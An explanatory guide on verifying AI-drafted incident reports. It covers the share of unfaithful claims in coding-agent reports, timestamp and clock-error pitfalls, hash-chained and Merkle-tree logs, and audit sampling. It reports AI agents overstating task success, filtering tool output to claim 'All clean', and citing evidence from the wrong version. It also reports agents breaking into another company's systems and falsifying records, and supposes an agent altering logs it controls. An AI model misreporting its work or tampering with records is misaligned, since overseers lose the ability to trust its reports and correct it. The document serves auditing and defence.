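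| Unfaithful claims in the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 273 | 62.76% |
| One | 62 | 14.25% |
| Two | 43 | 9.89% |
| Three or more | 57 | 13.10% |

In total, 162 reports (37.24%) had at least one claim that failed when checked. The true share could be higher, because a report whose only doubtful claims remained unresolved counts as having no failed claims.

Most individual claims held up. The accuracy figures that Yang and colleagues publish for their automatic detector imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims in that test, about one in five, were unfaithful. Reports with one or two unfaithful claims can account for at most 148 of these (62 + 2 × 43), so at least 336 came from the 57 reports with three or more. Those reports may simply be longer and contain more claims, but a checker who finds one failed claim still has good reason to examine the rest of that report closely.

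### What users caught

To find out which kinds of claims fail, Yang and colleagues used a different set of cases, drawn from 1,221 passages that an earlier study of developers' conversations with agents had marked as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. They could classify 339 of the resulting claims.

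The percentages below describe only errors that users noticed and agents conceded, so they may exaggerate the share of errors that are overstated claims of success. Users discover these when they open the program and find it still broken, but they may never notice a wrong count in the middle of a report.

| Category | Claims | Share | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | The work covers less, or achieves less, than the report claims |
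| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The report misdescribes a number, an action or the result of a check |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The report gives an unproven cause or a wrong rule |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | Real work or information is credited to the wrong source, object or version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

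When agents overstated their success, they had most often left work unfinished (110 claims). One agent merged code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded to the main repository, while the pull request it was supposed to update was linked to a contributor's separate copy. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

In another 71 claims, an agent promised behaviour that failed under some condition the promise covered. For example, one agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page still requested 100 results each time, which overrode the new default. A log entry for the changed setting would be accurate but would not show that users could see more results.

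In 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. In one case, an agent repaired a plug-in that had been freezing and tested it with a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in would start without hanging. It hung the next time the user tried it. An accurate report would have given the test result and said that nobody had yet tried the plug-in in the real program.

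The misreported observations include a count of 14 to-do files when there were ten. In another case, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and untidy formatting, kept only the output line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." Biome can print the "No fixes applied" line even when it has found problems, and a later check found a formatting error. A checker needs the full output to verify a claim like this, because the agent had filtered out any lines that listed errors.

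Faulty explanations often began as reasonable guesses. In one case, an agent was working on an application that played no sound. An assessment it had requested suggested that one audio component might not be receiving any signal, but the final report presented that component as the established cause. Later tests bypassed a larger part of the audio system, so they could not show which component was at fault. Claim 1 in the invented report also presents a possibility as a fact. If a model's notes survive, a checker can search them for the point where this change occurred.

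### Real evidence from the wrong object or version

Only 28 of the 339 claims credited real evidence to the wrong thing, but these are among the easiest to pass by mistake, because the log does contain a successful result, which may be recent and accurate. A checker can catch the error only by establishing exactly what that result applies to.

When the agent reported its fix "deployed and healthy", the healthy result was for an older commit (a saved version of the code with its own identifier). Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the build of the new version had not started. A checker who searched the log for "healthy" would have approved the claim, but comparing the commit in the health result with the one that contained the fix would have exposed the error.

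In another case, the timestamps contradicted an agent's claim that a fix was "already on that PR". The pull request had been closed and merged into the main code more than an hour before the agent created the fix. The agent had uploaded the fix to the branch, so a record of the upload would have seemed to support the claim.

Sometimes a claim names the wrong one of two similar-looking parts of a program. In one case, a user wanted a card on the screen to show the reason for an error. The agent instead changed a list on the settings page, then reported that the card would now show the reason. The report would have been accurate if it had named the settings page.

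The same mistake is easy to make with server logs. Suppose the log of the invented incident contained a passed health check for api-1 at 02:24:02, three seconds before api-1 restarted. The check would show nothing about the server after its restart, so it would not support the claim that service had recovered by 02:25. Besides the component and the time, a checker should match the environment, such as production or a test copy, and the version of the code or configuration. If the log lacks the version, the claim remains undetermined unless a deployment record shows which version was running at the time.

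### Security reports at Google and Cisco

Google security analysts reported similar errors in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025). In each comparison, they read two summaries of the same real incident, one written by a person at the time and the other by Gemini 1.5 Flash from the investigation notes. The analysts made 211 comparisons covering 50 incidents. They cited factual errors in the model's summary in 89 comparisons (42%) and in the human summary in 9 (4%).

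Gemini 1.5 Flash is several generations old, so the kinds of error it made are more useful now than the 42% figure. One summary overstated a success by implying that security software had blocked some malware before it ran, when the first stage had run and only the second was blocked. Another used the incident's internal codename as the name of the malware, and a third included a claim, found nowhere in the notes, that the project's owner was working to improve security. Kramer and colleagues had the model summarize notes that analysts had already written, so it made these errors without having to interpret a raw log.

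Cisco's incident response team, Talos, described its own trials in *AI-generated reporting* (2026). The team used AI to draft reports on tabletop exercises, in which an organisation's staff talk through a fictional security incident. It chose these reports partly because their author can check them at a glance, whereas the timestamps and file paths in a forensic report are difficult to verify by hand. The trials went fairly well, and the team predicted that AI would halve drafting time, but a report on a real intrusion would be a harder test.

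When the team edited several sample reports in one session, material from one report appeared in another, even after the team had deleted the first report's notes from the project. Cisco's solution was to run every prompt in a new session.

Details leaked from another incident can be hard to recognise because they may be specific and true of that incident. A checker can list every server name, account and network address in the report and search for each in the current incident's log. Any that do not appear need an explanation. This works less well when both incidents involved the same servers, since the names will match and only the times or events will be wrong.

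Cisco also found that a model can reach different conclusions from the same material. After a data breach, for example, it might recommend resetting every password in the organisation in one draft and only certain passwords in the next. A checker could generate a second draft and start with the claims on which the two disagree. Agreement would prove little, because both drafts could contain the same error.

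How well a report is written doesn't indicate whether it is accurate. Three reviewers at Cisco praised a sample report without knowing that a model had drafted it, and one said it had far fewer typos and grammatical mistakes than usual. But when the team asked a model to proofread full reports, it succeeded less than half the time. It invented grammatical errors, missed real ones, and gave different results when given the same request again. The best model the team tried, in late 2025, was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may proofread better.

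### How far the coding results carry over

The 37% figure is not an estimate of how many outage reports contain a false claim. The sessions in SWE-chat come from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, and Yang and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the results apply inside companies. A coding agent may also tend to report its own task as finished, a bias that matters less when a model only summarises other systems' logs.

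Longer reports are also more likely to contain an error, even if each claim is just as reliable. The coding reports in the detector test contained about six settled claims each, while an outage report with a detailed timeline could easily have thirty. If one claim in twenty were false and errors occurred independently, about 26% of reports with six claims would contain an error, compared with 79% of reports with thirty.

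The kinds of error are more likely to carry over to outage reports than the rates are. Outage reports also include claims that a fix worked or that service recovered, and the people writing them can attribute a result to the wrong system, as Cloudflare's engineers did when they installed credentials on a development copy. Faulty explanations may make up a larger share of the errors in outage reports, because explaining the cause is one of the main purposes of these reports. Timelines also need more attention than the coding results suggest. They were a weak point on SLS-Bench, and when Phan and colleagues prompted a much older model without their safeguards, timing errors (25.8%) were more common than invented events (21.4%).

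For the invented report, these results suggest first checking claim 7, that service had fully recovered by 02:25, and claim 1, that the password rotation caused the outage. The alert time in claim 3 would come next. The restarts in claim 4 can wait, because each has its own log entry and the exact minute matters little.

Claim 6, that nobody accessed customer data, should still be near the top of the list because the company may have to notify customers if the claim is wrong. None of these studies gives a failure rate for claims of that kind.

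## Whether the log itself can be relied on

The verdicts on the seven claims depend on the assumptions that the log gives the right times and that nobody has changed it since the incident. Researchers often make the same assumptions. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a review of how intrusion detectors handle time, examined 38 papers on software that looks for attacks in a computer's own records. In 28 of them, the researchers trusted the records or left tampering out of scope. None explained which conclusions would survive if someone had deleted, delayed or forged entries. A checker can test both assumptions for the few entries that decide a verdict.

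### What a timestamp refers to

A log entry may give the time of the event or the time the collecting software received the entry. The two are usually close, but the gap can grow during an outage because a server that has lost its connections may send entries late. Suppose api-2's first login failure reached the central log at 02:15:02. A model that used this time would calculate a delay of 70 seconds before the alert and write "within two minutes", as claim 3 does. The delay measured from the event time was 5 minutes 41 seconds.

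A single timestamp column can mix event times and collection times. Some log formats have room for only one timestamp, and OpenTelemetry recommends filling it with the event time if there is one and the collection time if not. A checker therefore has to find out what the timestamp means for each source in the file.

Time zones cause larger errors, though these are usually easier to spot. If one server logs in UTC and another in German summer time, their entries for the same moment are two hours apart. Errors are harder to spot on the night the clocks go back. In Germany, the hour from 02:00 to 03:00 then occurs twice, so a local timestamp of 02:10:31 could mean either of two moments an hour apart. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, guidance from Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and its partners in eight other countries, recommends UTC for this reason. It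 also recommends using one date format on all systems and recording times to the millisecond.

If a log drops fractions of a second, its timestamps don't show the order of events within the same second. Anything from 02:10:31.000 to 02:10:31.999 is recorded as 02:10:31, and sorting the file by time may put two entries with that timestamp in the wrong order.

### How far a clock can be wrong

A computer's clock runs slightly fast or slow, and this error, called drift, builds up. *Spectrum of Liability* (2026), a paper on collecting evidence aboard ships, calculates the drift for a recorder that sets its clock in harbour and cannot correct it at sea. The recorder's clock is very accurate, with an error of at most 0.1 parts per million, so it drifts by no more than 8.64 milliseconds a day, or about 0.26 seconds over a 30-day voyage. A clock with an error of 50 parts per million would drift by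 4.3 seconds a day and be 20 seconds out in less than five days.

Most servers avoid this by regularly asking a time server for the correct time over the network. The correction isn't perfect, because the answer takes a while to arrive and the time server's own clock may be slightly wrong. AWS's *ClockBound*, a program that keeps a computer's clock synchronised, calculates the largest error that could remain:

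Clock error bound = |local offset| + root dispersion + (root delay ÷ 2)

The local offset is the correction the computer still has to make to its clock. Root dispersion is the drift that has built up at the time servers between the computer and the reference clock, and root delay is the total network delay along that path. With an offset of 0.3 milliseconds, a dispersion of 0.5 and a delay of 2, the bound is 0.3 + 0.5 + 2/2, so the true time is within 1.8 milliseconds of the clock's reading.

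The bound grows until the next correction. ClockBound therefore gives programs an earliest and latest possible time for each event, along with a status that shows whether the clock is synchronised or running on its own. If the company saved this information on the night of the incident, the checker can look up the possible error.

Many companies don't save a record of their servers' clock error, and the error can be large. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, in which about 74% of the clocks were within 10 seconds of a reference clock. Cloud providers now offer far more accurate time, so the share today is probably higher. But a server that has lost contact with its time server keeps writing timestamps that look normal.

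Without synchronisation records, a checker can estimate a clock's error from an event whose time is known from another source. Forensic investigators call such an event a time anchor. For example, if api-2 sent a request to a payment company at 02:05:10 by its own clock, and the payment company received it at 02:05:28, api-2's clock was probably about 18 seconds slow. The estimate depends on the payment company's clock being right and on the request arriving quickly.

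### When timestamps establish an order

Suppose event A has the timestamp t(A) and comes from a clock that could be wrong by up to δ(A), including any rounding. A really happened somewhere between t(A) − δ(A) and t(A) + δ(A). The same is true of event B, with its own timestamp and its own possible error. A certainly came first only if the latest possible time for A is earlier than the earliest possible time for B. Heinzl and Nissl state this as a rule about the gap between the timestamps:

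t(B) − t(A) > δ(A) + δ(B)

In the invented incident, the database logged the password rotation at 02:10:04, and api-2 logged the first login failure at 02:10:31. These timestamps are 27 seconds apart. If each clock could be wrong by up to 20 seconds, the combined error could reach 40 seconds, so the timestamps don't show which event came first. The rotation could have happened at 02:10:24 and the failure at 02:10:11. If each clock were accurate to within 10 seconds, the combined error would be at most 20 seconds and the order would be certain.

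With 20 seconds of possible error on each clock, the login failures could have begun anywhere from 13 seconds before the password rotation to 67 seconds after it. This affects claim 1, that the rotation caused the outage, because the rotation cannot have caused the first failure if the failures began before it. The log doesn't support even the cautious wording "Login failures began 27 seconds after the password rotation."

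The verdict on claim 3 remains "contradicted" because the clocks can disagree by at most 40 seconds, and they would have to disagree by more than 3 minutes 41 seconds to change it. A checker can save time by investigating clock error only where it could change a verdict.

Entries from the same clock are easier to compare. If api-2's clock is 20 seconds slow all night, every api-2 entry is stamped 20 seconds early, but the entries are still in the right order. The last login failure is stamped 02:25:10, 20 seconds after api-2's restart entry. If api-2 logged that failure, the failure happened after the restart. If api-1 logged it, the timestamps come from two clocks and the gap is too small to show which happened first.

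Even timestamps from a single clock can be misleading if the server corrects the clock during the incident. A clock that is 20 seconds fast may jump back when it synchronises, so later entries get earlier timestamps. A restart is a likely time for such a correction, and the ASD's ACSC guidance recommends that time servers record events such as reboots.

### Proving order without clocks

Some events can only have happened in one order, whatever their timestamps show. A server cannot receive a message before another machine has sent it. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, used this fact to define "happened before" without physical clocks. Event a happened before event b if at least one of these is true:

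- Both events belong to the same process, and a comes first.
- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
- a happened before some third event, and that event happened before b.

A process here is a series of steps that happen one after another, such as a simple program. If neither of two events happened before the other, Lamport calls them concurrent. The "happened before" relation is therefore only a partial order, in which some pairs of events have no order.

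This could settle the order in claim 1. Suppose the database's log lists a refused login with request number 7731 after the password rotation, and api-2's first failure entry has the same request number. The database changed the password before it sent the refusal, and api-2 could not log the refusal before receiving it. The rotation therefore came before the first failure, even if the two clocks disagree by an hour.

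The argument holds only if the database logs events in the order they happened. A program that handles many requests at once may not do this. Lamport warns that even a single computer can have this problem if it runs several processes. If the database's log doesn't preserve the order, the checker has to compare the two timestamps instead, but both now come from the database's own clock.

In Lamport's definition, "a happened before b" means only that a could have affected b, not that it did. The definition is more useful for ruling causes out, because neither of two concurrent events can have affected the other. But a checker can conclude that two events were concurrent only if the logs include every message that might have linked them. Logs rarely do, so when they show no link between two events, the checker usually can't tell whether one could have affected the other.

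Some systems number events to track their order. In Lamport's scheme, each process has a counter, which it increases between events and includes in every message. A process that receives a message sets its own counter higher than the number in the message. An event that happened before another then always has the lower number. The reverse isn't true, so a checker who finds an event numbered 4 on api-1 and one numbered 7 on api-2 cannot conclude that the api-1 event came earlier.

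### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

Checking the times will not reveal a careful forgery, because someone who rewrites a log can make all the new times consistent with one another. The checksum saved with the verdict on claim 3 shows that nobody has changed the file since the checker exported it, but it cannot detect earlier changes.

Hashes can protect a log. A hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same value. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a typical design, used in a system for controlling what AI agents may do. Each row of the log stores a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash, which the software calculates from the first two and the row's contents.

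Here is a chain for three entries from the invented incident. The hashes are made up and much shorter than real ones:

| Number | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10:04, password rotated | 0000 | 7c1f |
| 2 | 02:10:31, first login failure | 7c1f | a94e |
| 3 | 02:16:12, engineer alerted | a94e | 03d8 |

Suppose someone wants claim 3 to look true and changes the time in entry 2 to 02:14:31, which would make the delay 1 minute 41 seconds. An auditor who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets 5b20, but the log still contains a94e. If the forger also replaced a94e with 5b20 in entry 2, the auditor would notice that entry 3 still gives a94e as the previous hash.

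The forger can avoid detection only by recalculating entry 3 as well, which changes its hash from 03d8 to e617. All three rows then agree, so an auditor who has only the log will find no fault in it. In a longer log, a short program could recalculate thousands of rows just as easily.

The forger cannot avoid changing the last hash. If someone else recorded 03d8 before the forgery, the auditor can compare it with e617 and see that the log has changed. The latest hash therefore has to be stored where the people and programs with access to the log cannot alter it, a step known as anchoring. The auditor also needs the anchor to detect entries removed from the end, because the first two rows would still form a valid chain without entry 3.

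The *aiAuthZ* design allows two kinds of anchor: storage that refuses to overwrite files, and a transparency log, which anyone can inspect. Keeping the hash in another of the company's own systems is weaker because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an auditor still has to trust the company.

Another option is a time-stamping authority, a service that signs a hash of the log entries together with the current time. *Spectrum of Liability* describes a system in which the signed message also includes the maximum error of the authority's clock. The signature proves that the entries existed by the stated time, give or take that error.

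Log entries are unprotected until someone lodges a hash that covers them. If the company lodges one every hour, on the hour, a person with access to the log at 02:50 could rewrite the whole record of an incident that began after 02:00 without breaking the hash chain or contradicting a lodged hash. A checker should therefore find out when the company lodged the first hash after the incident.

These methods are well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. It also describes Schneier and Kelsey's later method for machines that an intruder might take over. With this method, the intruder cannot alter entries made before the break-in without leaving a trace.

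An intact chain may also contain entries whose details have been erased. The *aiAuthZ* software can do this to old rows without breaking the chain, for instance to comply with a request to delete personal data. An auditor can still confirm that an agent asked to do something and whether the system allowed it, but any claim that depends on the erased details is undetermined.

### Checking one entry in a large log

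To check an entry in a hash chain against an anchor, the auditor has to recalculate every later hash up to the anchored one. This can mean processing millions of entries, some of which may contain confidential information. A Merkle tree avoids this problem. The software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until only one hash, called the root, is left.

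Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify this method for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Their example is a log of seven entries, numbered d0 to d6. An auditor who wants to check d3 needs that entry and three hashes from the tree, which they label c, g and l. The auditor then takes four steps:

1. Hash d3 to get d.
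2. Hash c and d together to get h.
3. Hash g and h together to get k.
4. Hash k and l together to get the root.

Hash c stands for entry d2, g for d0 and d1, and l for d4 to d6. If combining these with the hash of d3 gives the root that the company lodged elsewhere, d3 was in the log when the company lodged that root and has not changed since. The auditor can check this without seeing the other six entries.

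The proof becomes smaller relative to the log as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only about one hash. *Right to History* (2026) cites Crosby and Wallach, who showed that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof.

A Merkle tree can also show that a log has only grown. Suppose an auditor saved k, the root for the first four entries in the example, and returns when the log has seven. The auditor asks for l, which covers the last three entries, and hashes k and l together. If the result equals the new root, the first four entries haven't changed.

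A dishonest log keeper could maintain two versions of the log and show a different one to each auditor. Each version would pass every test on its own. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and treat each log as a trusted third party. Two auditors could discover the deception by comparing the roots they received, which is a good reason to publish the root.

### Who wrote the entries

An intact, anchored log proves that nobody has changed the covered entries since the anchor, but the entries may have been wrong when they were written. If api-2's clock was 20 seconds slow, the chain preserves the wrong time. The log may also be missing events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

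Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, splits the claim "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" into two tests. An auditor can look for changed entries by checking the chain against a hash that another party holds. To test completeness, the auditor has to compare the log with a record that the agent does not write, because nothing in a log reveals an event that nobody entered.

Zhao also argues that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. A tool-call record is normally good evidence about an AI agent because the surrounding software writes it. It is much weaker evidence if the agent can gain control of that software or edit the record.

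In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that agents had falsified records on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see.

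A second log from another organisation helps because nobody inside the first organisation can easily change both. When OpenAI's staff began to suspect their agents, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response. Its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the account on the outside service where the agents had stored the files. The companies had collected this information separately, so the match was much stronger evidence than two matching entries in one company's log would have been.

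Zhao gives an invented example in which a single company keeps three separate records. The company claims that a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. The agent writes one log, a server that issues permissions writes another, and the mail gateway, which every outgoing email has to pass through, writes the third. For one email, all three records agree:

| Time | Written by | Record |
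|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | permission server | a named user approves permission g-5531 for this recipient and attachment |
| 10:02:14 | agent | email sent under permission g-5531 |
| 10:02:15 | mail gateway | email delivered, with the same recipient and attachment |

The approval and the sending are only three seconds apart, so small clock errors could put their order in doubt. The permission number can settle the order if the server issues it only after a person has approved the request, because the agent could not have used g-5531 before the approval.

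The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm a second email in the chat window. The gateway delivered the email, but the permission server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, the company's claim is false. An auditor with only the agent's log might have accepted the click as an approval.

The second log has to come from a system that detected the event independently, so a copy of the first log does not count. Australia's *Information security manual* (2026) requires government bodies to send security logs to a central store as soon as possible after the events. This leaves an intruder less time to alter the entries, but an entry that was false when the server wrote it will still be false in the central store.

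Suppose an AI agent with full control of api-1 and api-2 restarted both servers in the invented incident and then drafted the report. The restart entries behind claim 4 would come from machines the agent could alter. A restart would also close each server's connections to the database, which runs elsewhere. If the database logs connections, and its log shows none from api-1 closing at about 02:24:05, the checker should not accept claim 4 based on api-1's own entry alone.

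## How many claims to check: sampling and what it proves

The invented report has only seven claims, so a checker can trace them all. Suppose the company's AI drafts 300 incident reports in a year, each with 20 claims. At ten minutes per claim, tracing all 6,000 would take 1,000 hours. The company could instead check a sample and use the result to judge the whole set. Financial auditors have detailed rules for doing this because they rarely have time to examine every payment.

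### Decisions to make before sampling

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), sets its rules for audit sampling in *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of the international standard ISA 530. In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The IAASB (2026), which writes the international standards, is consulting until December 15 on changes to several of them, but not to ISA 530.

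An auditor first defines the population, the whole set of items that the conclusion will cover, which here is the year's 6,000 claims. The GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which US government auditors use, requires them to test that the population is complete, since a sample can't represent reports missing from the list. It also calls for separate samples where the auditor needs separate conclusions. If the company changed models in June and wants a verdict on each model, it has two populations and needs a sample from each.

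The sampling unit is one item in the population, and the choice of unit can change the result greatly. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do financial work, sorted one model's answers into four groups by the number of claims they contained. The share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most, while the share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%. A company should therefore count reports to learn how many need correcting, and count claims to learn how far to trust a typical sentence.

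Readers may be unable to convert one rate into the other. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a published safety test in which a model gave five responses to each of 328 prompts. The developer reported that four prompts had produced a problem, but not how many responses had. Users needed the number of responses because they receive responses, not prompts.

Next, the auditor decides what counts as an error. Contradicted and unsupported claims are obvious candidates, but undetermined claims need a rule too. Under both the British and the American standard, an auditor who can't test an item, perhaps because the paperwork is lost, normally has to count it as an error. Replacing undetermined claims with easier ones would make the reports look better than they are. The checker can draw a replacement only when the test doesn't apply to the item, for example when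 the item is a recommendation such as "The team should review its alerts".

The last two decisions are the tolerable rate, which is the highest error rate the company could accept, and the confidence level, which is how sure it wants to be that the true rate is lower. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less when an auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when there is other evidence.

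The checker then numbers the claims from 1 to 6,000 and has a program pick at random. Saving the program's starting number, or seed, lets someone else reproduce the selection. Opening sentences may be more or less accurate than the rest, so taking the first claim in every report could skew the sample, though it would be quicker.

### The sample size when no errors are expected

Suppose a fraction p of the claims are false. A randomly chosen claim is then true with probability 1 − p, and n such claims are all true with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This simplifies slightly by ignoring that each draw leaves fewer claims to choose from.

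The company wants a clean sample to be unlikely if the error rate is as high as the tolerable rate. For 95% confidence, the probability has to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − confidence

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − p)

With a tolerable rate of 5%, this is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4, so the checker needs 59 claims. The same formula gives the other figures here:

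| Tolerable error rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

*On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) gives a shortcut for 95% confidence called the Rule of Three, which divides 3 by the tolerable error rate to get the number of claims to check. A 5% rate requires 60 claims, and a 1% rate requires 300.

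Government auditors in the United States often use the 45-item sample in the table's second row. According to the GAO manual, 90% confidence is generally enough for testing a company's controls because auditors also interview staff and watch procedures being carried out. Someone checking incident reports usually has less evidence beyond the sample, which is a reason to prefer 95%.

Population size has little effect on the sample needed unless the population is small. Rivest compares sampling to looking for black grains in well-mixed white sand, where a handful is as informative about a beach as about a bucket. In gov.si's *Statisticna tabela*, a Slovenian government table for testing animals for disease, detecting an infection present in 2% of animals with 95% confidence takes a sample of 149 from an unlimited population and 129 from a population of 500.

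Suppose all 59 claims in the company's sample are supported. If 5% or more of the 6,000 claims were false, a result this good would occur at most about 5% of the time, so the company can reasonably conclude that the error rate is below 5%. But 5% of 6,000 is 300, so there could still be a couple of hundred false claims.

### When an error turns up

If one of the 59 claims is false, the best estimate of the error rate is 1 in 59, or 1.7%. That is well below 5%, but the company can no longer be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 59 would contain no more than one error about 20% of the time, so the company can be only about 80% confident that the rate is lower. With 95% confidence, it can say only that the rate is below 7.8%.

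The PCAOB gives a similar example. An auditor who finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that the error rate is acceptably unlikely to exceed 5%, but an auditor who finds two may not. Although two in 60 is only 3.3%, a population with a 5% error rate would produce two or fewer errors in about 42% of such samples.

A company that expects some errors should start with a larger sample. These are the GAO manual's sizes for a tolerable rate of 5% and 90% confidence:

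| Sample size | Errors allowed |
|---|---|
| 45 | 0 |
| 78 | 1 |
| 105 | 2 |
| 132 | 3 |
| 158 | 4 |

At 95% confidence, allowing one error requires checking 93 claims. Checking 59, finding one error, and then checking another 34 to reach 93 gives the reports a second chance to pass. With a true error rate of 5%, they would pass on the first attempt 4.8% of the time and on the second another 2.6%. The risk of wrongly accepting them would be about 7.5%, above the 5% that 95% confidence allows. The GAO tells auditors not to judge an enlarged sample by the original table, and generally to consult a sampling specialist before enlarging one.

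The cause of an error matters as well as the number of errors. Suppose the false claim gives the time the central log received an entry instead of the time of the event. Other reports may contain the same mistake. The FRC suggests that when errors share a feature, the auditor may identify every item with that feature and test those too. Here, the checker would examine every timestamp taken from the same log column.

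The FRC allows an error to be treated as a fluke, which auditors call an anomaly, only in "extremely rare circumstances", after further tests have established with a high degree of certainty that the error does not affect the rest of the population. By this standard, a company could not dismiss an error just because the model doesn't usually make it.

### Sampling within one report

Sampling works much less well on a single report. Suppose a long report contains 40 claims, two of them false, and the checker picks 10 at random. Each draw now changes what is left, so the checker needs the hypergeometric formula, which describes sampling without putting items back:

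P(at least one false claim found) = 1 − C(N − b, u) ÷ C(N, u)

N is the number of claims, b is the number that are false, u is the number checked, and C(N, u) is the number of ways to choose u claims from N.

Suppose two of a report's 40 claims are false, and a checker picks 10 claims at random to check. The probability that the first false claim is among the 30 unchecked claims is 30/40. If it is, the probability that the second is also unchecked is 29/39. Multiplying the two gives 0.56, so the checker has a 56% chance of missing both false claims and a 44% chance of finding at least one.

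| Claims checked, out of 40 | Chance of finding an error if two are false | Chance if one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 13% |
| 10 | 44% | 25% |
| 20 | 76% | 50% |
| 31 | 95% | 78% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) uses the same example, a document with 40 claims of which two are false, to ask how much a reader should trust a document that has passed a partial check. The answer depends on how much the reader trusted it beforehand. Let p be the probability that the document has no false claims, and m the probability that the check misses every false claim if there are any. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a pass is:

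p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × m)

Suppose 60% of the company's long reports are free of false claims and the others have two each. Checking five claims in a report with two false ones misses both 76% of the time, so finding no errors raises the reader's confidence that a report is free of false claims from 60% to only 66%. Finding none in ten raises it to 73%. A note saying "spot-checked, no errors found" is therefore weak evidence about a particular report.

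A checker would need to test 31 of the 40 claims to have a 95% chance of finding an error if two were false, and 38 if only one were. By then the checker has already opened the logs and learned how the system fits together, so checking the remaining claims adds little work. Rivest writes that an election auditor would, in the worst case, have to test everything to find out whether any fraud occurred at all.

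For one report of ordinary length, it is better to check every claim. A full check also makes sense when software can do the work. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a companion standard on evidence, lists automated tests among the cases that may suit a 100% examination. A program can look up every server name and timestamp in all 300 reports with little more effort than for one. People can then focus on claims the program cannot settle, such as those about cause.

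### Checking some kinds of claim more heavily

A random sample of all 6,000 claims would consist mostly of routine ones. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of statements by coding agents, sampled extra diagnoses and explanations because plain factual statements far outnumbered them. This mattered because about 10% of the root-cause diagnoses were wrong, a higher rate than for plain facts.

Dividing a population into groups and sampling each one separately is called stratification. A company could group its claims by how much harm an error would do. The first group might include claims about access to customer data, the second claims about cause, scope and recovery, and the third individual times, counts and actions. With invented results, the year's check might look like this:

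| Consequence of an error | Claims | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 300 | 300 | 9 | 9 |
| Moderate | 900 | 90 | 9 | 90 |
| Minor | 4,800 | 60 | 1 | 80 |
| Total | 6,000 | 450 | 19 | 179 |

The checker found 19 errors in 450 claims, or 4.2%. This overstates the error rate for the year because the checker deliberately examined a larger share of the claims in the first two groups, where errors were more common. To correct for this, the company multiplies each group's error rate by the number of claims in the group and adds the results, which gives an estimate of 179 errors in 6,000 claims, or 3.0%.

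The last group's figure is the least certain because it comes from a single error. At 95% confidence, up to 7.7% of those claims could be false, which would be about 370 errors. Each would matter less, but a company that cares about the overall error rate should check more than 60 claims from this group.

The FRC also warns that results from one group apply only to that group. A clean sample of restart times shows nothing about diagnoses.

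Drawing separate conclusions about many groups requires larger samples, because each conclusion is another chance to be wrong. Suppose the company wants to certify that ten teams' reports each have an error rate below 5%. If it checks 59 claims per team and finds no errors, each certificate has up to a 5% risk of being wrong, and the risk that at least one is wrong could be far higher. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) divides the permitted risk among the groups. Each team then gets 0.5%, which requires checking 104 claims per team and finding no errors.

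### Hand-picked checks

An experienced engineer might skip the random draw and check the claims that look wrong, which is often the fastest way to find errors. In *AgenticFinBench*, the worst-affected 10% of questions contained between 38% and 93% of the unconfirmed claims, depending on the model and its set-up. A checker who can guess where the bad answers are will therefore find many more errors per hour than one who picks at random.

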